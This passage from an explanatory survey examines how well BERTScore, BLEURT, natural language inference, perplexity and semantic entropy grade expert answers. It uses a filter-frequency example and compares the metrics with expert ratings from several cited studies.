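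These figures are respectable, but they only measure whether the scores are in the right order. A grader also needs the score to drop sharply when a number is wrong, and "2%" against "20%" still scored 0.97. When Huang and colleagues compared rule-based changes in two unrelated sentences, the smaller change got the higher similarity only 48% of the time. That test is somewhat harsh because it ranks changes by absolute size, so going from 1 to 3 counts as a smaller change than going from 100 to 110.

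Newer embedding models also have trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 models, several of them built on large language models. They generated 1,000 financial questions, each with a right and a wrong answer that differed only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer mentioned a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. A model passed if the question's embedding was closer to the right answer's embedding than to the wrong answer's.

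The average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. Accuracy also varied a good deal with the format of the numbers. It averaged 62% for numbers such as 0.8, 51% for three-digit integers like the 159 in our reference, and 50% for four-digit integers. A model called NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8.

This task is harder than grading against a reference, because the model has to work out that 20 is more than 15, while a grader only needs to notice that two numbers differ. The near-chance results mean that embeddings contain little information about the size of a number, but not that a grader would confuse 159 Hz with 159 kHz half the time.

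The audit by Frias comes closer to a grader's task. It examined a working system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning, and rejected any rewrite that scored below 0.60. All 56 rewrites that changed the meaning scored at least 0.83, so they all passed. In two sets of examples, the AUC for telling changed quantities and units from faithful rewordings was 0.16 and 0.07, where guessing would give 0.5. This means that a rewrite with a wrong quantity or unit usually scored higher than a faithful one. The sets were small, with 15 faithful rewordings in total, but we would fear the same result for Answers A and B.

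### Tests on negation and opposites

In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand. In one version they replaced a word with its opposite, and in another they changed a word that did not affect the reviewer's opinion. The average scores for the two versions differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on all three metrics. A review edited to call a pizza "the worst" instead of "the best" had a BERTScore of 0.86, while one with "crusted" changed to "layer" had 0.90.

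A much larger test the following year seemed to contradict this. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) inserted one error at a time into machine translations, using 35 types of error that included negations, opposites and wrong numbers. They checked whether each of 14 metrics scored the original above the damaged version. BERTScore and other metrics based on language models did far better than string-matching metrics, and their accuracy was mostly above 95%.

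Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, obtained nearly the opposite result by changing the comparison. Their test compares a correct paraphrase with a near copy that contains an error. In one reference, trade has grown to more than "$100 billion" a year. The paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars", and the near copy has "$814 billion". BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than guessing.

The two studies are compatible because they used different tests. Karpinska and colleagues compared texts that were identical except for the error, so a metric passed if its score dropped at all. Chen and Eger required the drop to be larger than the penalty for rewording. Their test is more relevant to expert question answering, where candidate answers come from different models and are worded differently. It is also deliberately difficult, and its results depend on the sentences used. *Global Explainability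 of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) ran a similar comparison and found that, on one set of English sentences, the metrics scored the paraphrase higher on average.

Some current models handle negation better. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) evaluated 20 models on several kinds of negation. Apart from Sentence-T5, which was trained for similarity, the models that turn each text into a single embedding did poorly on every kind. Late-interaction models, which also embed the texts separately but keep one vector per token, did well, as did nearly all the models that process both texts together. A model that processes both texts together can compare "attenuated" with "not attenuated" directly, whereas a single embedding has to be useful for any later comparison.

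Frias also found large differences between embedding models. He compared reversed statements with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, so that word overlap could not distinguish them. The two best of nine setups had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so at least some embeddings can represent negation. In practice, though, reversing a statement takes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it often replaces most of the words. When Frias compared reversals worded like the original with agreeing statements worded differently, the AUC was 0 in 13 of 18 cases, which means that every reversal scored above every agreeing statement. Each case had only ten pairs of each kind.

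Embedding similarity scores can also miss omissions. He et al. cut off the ends of summaries and found that BERTScore's F1 did not reliably fall, because precision rose as recall dropped. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found in a newer test that no reference-based metric reliably distinguished partial summaries from complete ones. An answer to the filter question that leaves out what happens above the cutoff could likewise score as high as a complete answer.

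### Why no cutoff works

Truong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and several related sentences, using MPNet, a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. If "Global warming is real" is the reference answer, the wrong candidate scores higher than the right one.

| Cutoff | Wrong answer (0.81) | Right answer (0.78) |
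|---|---|---|
| 0.78 or lower | accepted | accepted |
| Above 0.78, up to 0.81 | accepted | rejected |
| Above 0.81 | rejected | rejected |

If a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, no cutoff can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. Rescaling the scores or choosing a stricter cutoff doesn't help, because neither changes which answer scores higher.

Using one cutoff for all questions also causes errors, even when the scores rank the answers to each question correctly. Saadany and Orăsan reported a BERTScore of 0.89 for a translation that turned happiness into anger, and 0.52 for a correct translation of a different sentence. Any cutoff low enough to accept the correct translation would also accept the wrong one.

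One pair of sentences shows that a cutoff can fail, but not how often. That depends on how many wrong answers closely follow the reference's wording and how many right answers depart from it. Frias tested five cutoffs that were in use or recommended, with nine embedding setups and two tasks, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525, while guessing would score 0.5. At LlamaIndex's default cutoff of 0.8, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

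Choosing the cutoff more carefully helped only a little. The best cutoffs for similarly worded and differently worded texts differed by a median of 0.26, and a grader doesn't know in advance which kind it will receive. The test items were short hypotheses and instructions that Frias built to be difficult, so error rates for ordinary expert answers may well be lower. An evaluator who wants to use a cutoff would have to measure those rates on answers from the relevant field, including some wrong answers that use the expert's wording.

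### Training the metric on human ratings

BERTScore uses a language model without further training. Other metrics train the model on human judgments so that it can learn which differences people care about. The best known of these is BLEURT, which Google researchers introduced in 2020. It feeds the reference and the candidate into a BERT model, and a final layer turns the output into a quality score. The developers trained BLEURT first on artificially altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings of machine translations.

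But ratings are expensive, and Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that metrics trained on them may generalize poorly to new subjects. Such a metric can also learn only from the errors in its training data. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh found in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) that a later version, BLEURT-20, gave 0.67 to a sentence that negated the reference.

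NegBLEURT is a small version of BLEURT trained further on about 62,000 sentence pairs, mostly negated sentences and correct paraphrases. NegMPNet is MPNet with the same further training. The table shows how strongly each metric reacts to errors from Karpinska and colleagues' test. A higher value means a larger drop in the score.

| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
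| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite word | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Negation training helps a metric detect negation, and part of the benefit carries over to opposites, but it does little for numbers. NegBLEURT would probably catch Answer C, but it is three times as sensitive to a spelling mistake as to a wrong number, even though the wrong number matters more in an engineering answer. It is also barely sensitive to word order, although that may be a weakness of the small model it was built from.

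The training also lowered NegMPNet's average score for retrieving relevant documents from 43.1 to 36.1, and its score on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, from 65.6 to 30.8. Truong and colleagues used more varied training sentences, including hedged statements such as "I will probably go to school". With their model, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity to the correct paraphrase rose to 0.85. On a search test that depends on negation, the share of fully correct rankings rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. But the general retrieval score again fell, from 43.1 to 35.8. An evaluator who needs the embeddings only for grading can accept that loss. The larger problem is that every type of error seems to need its own training data, and experts make distinctions that no general collection covers.

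### Closeness and agreement

Better embeddings may not be enough, because two sentences can be similar without agreeing. Chen and Eger give the example of a reference about 50,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine and a candidate about 5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia. Both report military casualties in the same war, so even a perfect measure of similarity could correctly score them highly. Likewise, "159 Hz" and "159 kHz" differ by a factor of 1,000, but both are cutoff frequencies and have far more in common than most pairs of sentences.

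Chen and Eger propose using natural language inference instead, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A candidate is good if it and the reference each follow from the other. On their test of paraphrases against near copies of translations, metrics based on this idea did roughly 30% to 50% better than the best standard metric not trained on ratings. They did worse than the leading metrics on ordinary translation benchmarks, but combining the two kinds of metric improved results on both.

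Inference models also make mistakes. One that Frias tested had an AUC of 0.83 on the first set of rewritten instructions but 0.53 on a second, separately written set. Requiring the two texts to imply each other is also too strict for many expert questions. Answer B includes the formula 1/(2πRC), which is correct and useful but does not follow from a reference that gives only the result. An inference model without knowledge of electronics could not distinguish this addition from a false one.

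## What does perplexity measure, if not correctness?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Unlike the similarity metrics, it can be computed without a reference answer. A false text can be easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't show that an answer is correct.

### From probabilities to perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the evaluator averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities. The result is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

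log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model has read the filter question, and "It is 159 Hz" consists of four tokens to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.625. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.47. Their average is 0.69, so the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1.

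Developers use perplexity to compare models by checking which one best predicts a fixed text, usually a large collection that the models did not see in training. Evaluators can also keep the model fixed and compare answers, treating low perplexity as a good sign. The calculation is the same, but comparing answers this way does not test whether they are true.

### Why a probable answer can be wrong

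The table shows what the same model might assign to three other short answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 1000 Hz" | No | 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.625 | 1.78 |
| "It is 159 Hz" | Yes | 0.5, 0.8, 0.25, 0.625 | 2.00 |
| "It is 159 kHz" | No | 0.5, 0.8, 0.25, 0.1 | 3.16 |
| "It is 159 hertz" | Yes | 0.5, 0.8, 0.25, 0.05 | 3.76 |

Leaving 2π out of the formula gives 1000, the cutoff in radians per second rather than hertz. If this mistake is common in the model's training text, "1000" can be more probable than "159", and the wrong answer gets the best score. A correct answer that spells out "hertz" gets the worst score, because engineers seldom write the word after a number. Rare technical terms have the same effect, so an expert who writes "the −3 dB point" may get a higher perplexity than a beginner who uses a vaguer everyday phrase.

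The wrong unit, "kHz", raises the perplexity by 58% in this four-token answer but would raise it by less than 5% in a 40-token answer. BERTScore's penalty also shrinks as the answer gets longer.

A model also divides its probability among all the ways to word an answer. Suppose another model gives 15% to "159 Hz", 15% to "about 160 Hz", 10% to "159 hertz", 10% to "1,000 radians per second" and 25% to "1000 Hz". The correct answers total 50%, but the most probable single wording, "1000 Hz", is wrong.

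Perplexities from different models are often not comparable, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The four token probabilities for "It is 159 Hz" multiply to 1/16. If another tokenizer split the same text into eight tokens and its model gave the text the same total probability, the perplexity would be 1.41 instead of 2. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens removes this difference. A probability of 1/16 is 4 bits, and the answer is 12 bytes long, so both models would score 0.33 bits per byte.

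Even then, the score depends heavily on the kind of text. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports that the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 0.202 bits per byte on private code, 0.404 on research papers and 0.678 on solutions to mathematics problems. A limit that suited one of these would make little sense for another. Because perplexity in one domain may not carry over to others, Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains.

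### Lower loss and greater capability

Perplexity is much more informative about models than about answers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure of progress for AI developers and as a basis for safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict a very large body of text. The resulting model is called a base model.

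OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code held out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by roughly 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

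In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) predicted the scores of 19 open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The predictors were each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers, and the main result was about the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts.

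Even among models with the same perplexity, later releases scored higher, by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. Much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

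The recent acceleration also appears in the loss but not in the benchmarks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note, reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break in early 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, which can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Estimates of the acceleration range from about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI's chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. None of this overturns the general finding that models with lower loss tend to be more capable.

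### From a model's average to a single answer

A model's low-perplexity answers are not necessarily its correct ones. The loss in OpenAI's chart is an average over a fixed text, so many individual successes and failures cancel out. An answer may have only 40 tokens, too few for the same averaging to be reliable. The model has also usually written the answer itself, mostly by choosing tokens it gave a high probability, so its wrong answers tend to have low perplexity too.

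A better model may also be better at predicting mistakes. If many posts on a forum leave out 2π, a model lowers its loss on that forum by giving "1000 Hz" a high probability in such posts. The same model may be very good at electronics when the context suggests that a correct answer will follow. Both abilities lower its loss, because loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote.

A more accurate model can have higher perplexity, even when perplexity is measured on entirely correct text. Suppose two models each answer ten questions with a single token. Model X gets eight right, giving the correct token a probability of 0.9 on those eight and 0.001 on the other two. Model Y gets six right, giving the correct token a probability of 0.6 on those six and 0.3 on the other four. The perplexity of the correct answers is 4.3 for Model X and 2.2 for Model Y, so choosing the model with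 lower perplexity would select Model Y, which makes twice as many mistakes.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives this kind of result mathematically. A more confident model gets lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match its confidence. The paper also proves, for a class of Transformers (the type of network behind most language models), that if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts incorrectly with very low perplexity. The proof shows that such sequences exist, but not how often they occur in answers to real questions.

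### Using a model's confidence to predict its errors

A test of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones has to use answers from the same model. The usual measure is again the AUC, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

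Some methods use the token probabilities of the answer. Others ask the model how sure it is. A third approach, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log₂ p), where p is the share of answers in a group

Evaluators often form the groups using natural language inference, putting two answers together if each follows from the other. This keeps probability from being split among different wordings of the same answer, provided the inference model classifies them as equivalent. Here are three possible sets of five answers about the filter.

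| Five answers from one model | Shares of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 159 Hz, 159 Hz, 159 hertz, 0.159 kHz, 159 Hz | 1 | 0 bits |
| 159 Hz, 159 kHz, 1000 Hz, 159 Hz, 500 Hz | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 bits |
| 1000 Hz, 1000 Hz, 1000 Hz, 1000 Hz, 1000 Hz | 1 | 0 bits |

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a real case with the same spread as the second row. A small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and a token entropy of 0.000 bits, as if it were certain, but five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. Because the semantic entropy was high, the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered "B". Ordinary sampling from a model this confident would almost always return "D", so the five samples presumably came from settings that added randomness. The small models in the paper often gave their wrong answers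 token probabilities above 0.999, so token entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Token probabilities do better in other tests. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUCs for Gemma-7B, a small open model from 2024. In the table, predictive entropy uses token probabilities to measure how spread out the answers are, without grouping the answers by meaning. P(true) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

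| Questions | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.787 | 0.758 | 0.670 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.598 |
| NQ (web searches) | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.647 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.573 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.842 | 0.678 | 0.790 |

On the first four sets, grouping by meaning adds at most 0.031, which is about the margin of error. On the biomedical questions it adds 0.164. One likely reason is that specialists have many names for the same gene, drug or disease, so wordings differ even when the answers agree. This is the most encouraging result in the table for expert questions, although it comes from one model and one field.

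Other datasets give much weaker results. In one test in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the AUC was 0.68 for the probability of the whole answer, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for the confidence the model stated in words. In another, semantic entropy scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, with a margin of about 0.04. The confidence derived from it differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 92 percentage points, which suggests that the model was repeatedly giving the same wrong answers.

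Semantic entropy also cannot rank candidate answers to the same question. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) notes that some researchers separate uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular response. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question. If a model's repeated answers to the filter question have an entropy of 1.92 bits, that figure is the same for Answers A, B and C. It can help to decide which questions an expert should check.

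### Errors that a model repeats

Even with an AUC of 0.84, semantic entropy misses the case in the last row of the filter table. A model that leaves out 2π every time gets an entropy of 0, the same as a model that is always right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and found an AUC of only 0.58. Mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but scores within each group varied by more than this difference. The paper explains that models learn the misconceptions and repeat them confidently.

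Classifiers that read the model's internal activations did considerably better on this problem, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.92, so the activations carry some information about correctness that the spread of answers lacks. But these classifiers have to learn from answers already marked right or wrong, and in a specialist field that marking again requires an expert. Drawing more samples doesn't require one, but if the model consistently makes a mistake like "1000 Hz", a hundred samples would only make it look more certain than five did.

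## How closely do automatic scores agree with experts?

The filter answers show that an automatic score can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with ordinary answers. In most comparisons with human judgments, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score the better of two answers higher only a little more often than chance. They do better mainly on factual questions whose answers can be worded in only a few ways.

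### Choosing the better of two answers

Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics against their experts' choices between pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums. Some pairs contained a popular human answer and one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Others contained two human answers, one with more votes. The table shows each method's pairwise accuracy against the experts' choices.

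| Way of choosing | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 model trained on human preferences | 69% |
| The longer answer | 68% |
| BLEURT | 62% |
| Lower perplexity, measured with GPT-2 | 60% |
| ROUGE | 58% |
| BERTScore | 57% |
| Coin toss | 50% |

Experts in the same field agreed with one another on about 80% of pairs, which is a practical ceiling for any metric. ROUGE agreed with the experts on 58% of pairs and BERTScore on 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE and BERTScore could be tested on only 109 pairs because the history questions had no spare human answer to serve as a reference. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points, so neither metric was clearly better than guessing.

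Length probably did well because these experts valued completeness, and longer answers can cover more. But length is not a dependable guide. In 637 pairs comparing a human answer with one from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, non-expert judges chose the longer answer only 52% of the time.

The metrics did even worse on some of the comparisons that Xu and colleagues took from earlier studies. In one set from Krishna and colleagues' study, which paired human answers with a model's answers, ROUGE agreed with the judges on 43% of pairs and BERTScore on 46%. Choosing the answer with lower perplexity matched the judges' choice on only 28%. The judges preferred the human answer in 81% of the pairs, and human writing is usually less predictable to a language model than another model's output.

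Some of the earlier judges had also compared answers on factuality alone. On 149 such pairs from the WebGPT study, ROUGE agreed with the judges 46% of the time and BERTScore 48%. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against evidence documents, reached 69%. This suggests that a tool designed to check facts can do better than a general similarity metric, although it needs relevant, reliable documents.

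The expert comparisons have two other weaknesses. The experts gave an overall preference, which depends on clarity as well as correctness, and the reference answers came from the forums, not from specialists. LFQA-E, by Fan and colleagues, has better references. It contains 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons. The Chinese questions come from practice papers and postgraduate entrance examinations, and teachers and professors wrote the references. The English questions come from Reddit, and two annotators had to approve each reference.

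Fan and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons difficult by pairing student answers with similar marks, forum answers with similar votes, and answers from two models of similar strength. Annotators could also declare a tie. The table shows how often each method gave the same verdict as the annotators.

| | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
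| ROUGE | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 as a model grader | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |

Three further annotators with doctorates scored between 73 and 80 on the same task.

Ties explain only a small part of the poor results. ROUGE and BERTScore almost never produce a tie, so they misjudge nearly all the comparisons that annotators called ties. When Fan and colleagues left these out, ROUGE's average rose to 55.7% and BERTScore's to 56.3%. The increase suggests that annotators declared a tie in only about 3.5% of the English comparisons and 7.5% of the Chinese ones.

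The annotators of the English answers chose the shorter answer more often than the longer one, the opposite of the earlier study's result. They were looking for the reference's key points in each answer, so extra material received no credit. Whether length predicts quality therefore depends partly on the judges' instructions.

Among the model graders in LFQA-E, GPT-5 dates from 2025 and most of the others, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, are older, so their scores are weak evidence about the graders available at the end of 2026. The ROUGE results are not outdated in this way, because the formula has not changed. The LFQA-E pairs are also harder than those of Xu and colleagues. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 70.0% of the earlier pairs but with the annotators on only 57.5% of the LFQA-E pairs.

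### Rating answers one at a time

A choice between two answers does not show whether either is correct. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) had a biodiversity expert rate 100 answers about plants individually, from 1 to 5, for accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and use of botanical terms. The answers came from Llama models that the researchers had trained further on 16,962 questions and answers drawn from French botanical descriptions.

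Pearson's correlation with the accuracy rating was about 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. A linear fit on BERTScore, the best of the three, would therefore explain about 10% of the variation in accuracy ratings (0.32 squared). The expert's fluency rating had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy, so it predicted accuracy at least as well as BERTScore did. With 100 answers, the differences between these correlations are well within the margin of error.

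BERTScore tracked relevance somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.42. No metric had a correlation above 0.11 with the use of botanical terms, which is a serious weakness in a field where using the right term is often part of answering correctly.

However, these correlations probably make the metrics look worse than they are, because the accuracy ratings hardly varied. The ratings averaged 4.74 out of 5 across 100 answers, so if the expert gave only whole marks, at least 74 answers received a 5. Any differences in BLEU or BERTScore among those answers reflect wording or detail and cannot correspond to differences in the accuracy rating.

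Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If a set of answers with varied quality has a correlation r, and we keep only a part of it in which the ratings are less spread out, the new correlation is

r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings in the narrow set divided by their spread in the full set. With r = 0.60 and u = 1/3, the correlation falls to 0.24, even though the metric has not changed.

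The formula assumes that good and bad answers follow the same straight-line trend. A weak botanical system might give many wrong answers that share few words with the reference, and adding these to the test would raise the correlation. But if the added answers were like Answer A, with the reference's wording and a wrong unit, they would get some of the highest similarity scores and the correlation would fall. The reported figures aren't enough to determine which case is more likely.

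Nainia and colleagues argue that high-scoring answers may contain critical errors, but their three printed examples mostly show good answers with low scores.

- The first reference says only that the hairs on a leaf are white. The system's answer adds that they are dense and semi-erect. It received full marks for accuracy and completeness, but a BLEU of 1.7 out of 100 and a ROUGE-L of 22.
- The second question asks about the base of a leaf, and the reference also describes the tip. An answer that described only the base again received full marks for accuracy and completeness, with a BLEU of 8.2.
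- The third answer lists the organs mentioned in a description but leaves out the flower stalk. It received 5 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and a ROUGE-L of 80.

Only the third comes close to being a faulty answer with a high score, and its fault is a small omission. Other studies introduced errors deliberately and showed that false statements can score well, but the botanical study does not measure how often a real system produces high-scoring false statements.

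Comparing averages is also misleading. Nainia and colleagues treat BERTScore's mean of 0.93 as a sign that it follows the expert more closely, but a metric that gave every answer 0.93 would have the same mean and could not distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

A rough conversion makes the botanical results easier to compare with the pairwise ones. If both the ratings and the metric's scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the metric chooses the better of two answers with probability

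1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.22 gives 57%, and 0.32 gives 60%. The botanical ratings bunch together near the top, so these are only approximations, but they are close to the 57% and 58% that Xu and colleagues found. Lawyers' judgments give a still weaker result: in tests of DeCE, a method that grades answers against criteria, ROUGE-L and BLEU had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 with those judgments, which corresponds to about 54%.

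### Questions that suit similarity scores

Similarity metrics don't do badly everywhere. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected answers from seven language models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The raters saw a reference beside each answer. The questions came from three datasets:

- **ASQA** has ambiguous factual questions. "Who won the final?", for example, has a different answer for each year, and the dataset lists a short answer for each meaning.
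- **ANTIQUE** has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, including requests for advice and opinions.
- **WikiEval** has factual questions about 50 Wikipedia pages.

Xian and colleagues computed Kendall's correlation separately for each of the seven models. The table gives the median, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Exact match here means checking whether the accepted short answers occur in the long answer.

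| | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.50) | not used | not used |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.21) | 0.43 (0.34 to 0.60) |
| BERTScore | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.24) | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.19) | 0.43 (0.34 to 0.60) |
| GPT-4 grader with detailed instructions | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.61) | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.74) | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53) |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did as well as the model grader. A Kendall correlation of 0.43 means that, ignoring ties, the metric orders about 72% of pairs correctly. On ANTIQUE, the same two metrics did no better than guessing, and Xian and colleagues report negative average correlations of −0.06 for ROUGE-L and −0.17 for BERTScore.

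Exact match does well on ASQA because the essential part of each answer is a name, a date or a number that people write in only a few ways. It checks only whether that item appears, so the wording of the rest of the answer doesn't affect the score. ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare the whole text, so the detail that decides correctness has little effect on their scores.

WikiEval suits automatic scores better than ANTIQUE does because WikiEval's questions have closed answers. Xian and colleagues point to this difference, but the wrong answers probably matter too, since a model that doesn't know a fact from a Wikipedia page is likely to mention the wrong people or events, and its answer then shares fewer words with the reference. On ANTIQUE, two people can give equally good advice in entirely different words.

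Similarity to a reference is therefore most useful when right answers resemble the reference and wrong ones do not. The filter question has a closed answer, like the WikiEval questions, but meets neither condition. Many questions in engineering and medicine also have closed answers, and a single wrong unit or missing "not" can make a response to them incorrect.

The WikiEval result is tentative because each correlation covers at most 50 answers. It also may not carry over to specialist questions, since WikiEval's questions are general knowledge. ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to fall as answers grew longer, so a developer who switched to a model that writes longer answers might see lower scores even if the answers were just as accurate.

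### Why specialist studies still report similarity scores

Despite these results, similarity scores remain common in specialist fields, mainly because there are so many answers to grade. *CRISS* (Seth, Beheshti and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for cancer registrars, who turn medical records into standard codes. The researchers tested 22 model configurations on 208 questions, which produced about 4,600 answers. They judged a full expert review impractical, so they used ROUGE, BERTScore and cosine similarity alongside two model graders.

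They argue that similarity metrics are useful as a first check on a system that may answer hundreds of questions a day, because the metrics cost little to run, are reproducible and don't depend on a model grader. They chose BERTScore because registrars can express the same fact in different ways. For instance, "Bladder NOS" and the code "C67.9" refer to the same site in the body.

The results show the risk of relying on that first check. Experienced registrars had sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty.

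| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Highest mark for any model from the model graders (out of 5) | 4.39 | 4.25 | 2.94 |

All three similarity scores were highest on the hard questions, where the model graders gave by far the lowest marks. One likely reason is that the reference answer to an easy question may be little more than a code, so a correct answer that explains the code consists mostly of words the reference lacks. The reference for a complicated case probably contains more of the terms that any answer on the subject would use.

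Similarity scores were also higher for the models that gave definite answers more often. Open models run locally averaged a BERTScore of 0.58, against 0.54 for proprietary models with access to the same registry documents. The proprietary models expressed caution or declined to answer in 23% of cases, compared with 15% for the local models. When a record is ambiguous, the best response may be that "the primary site cannot be determined", but this has little in common with a reference that names a site. Seth and colleagues warn that the local models' higher scores do not show that those models are clinically better. Their study has no expert ratings of the answers, so it cannot show how closely any of the scores matches a registrar's judgment.

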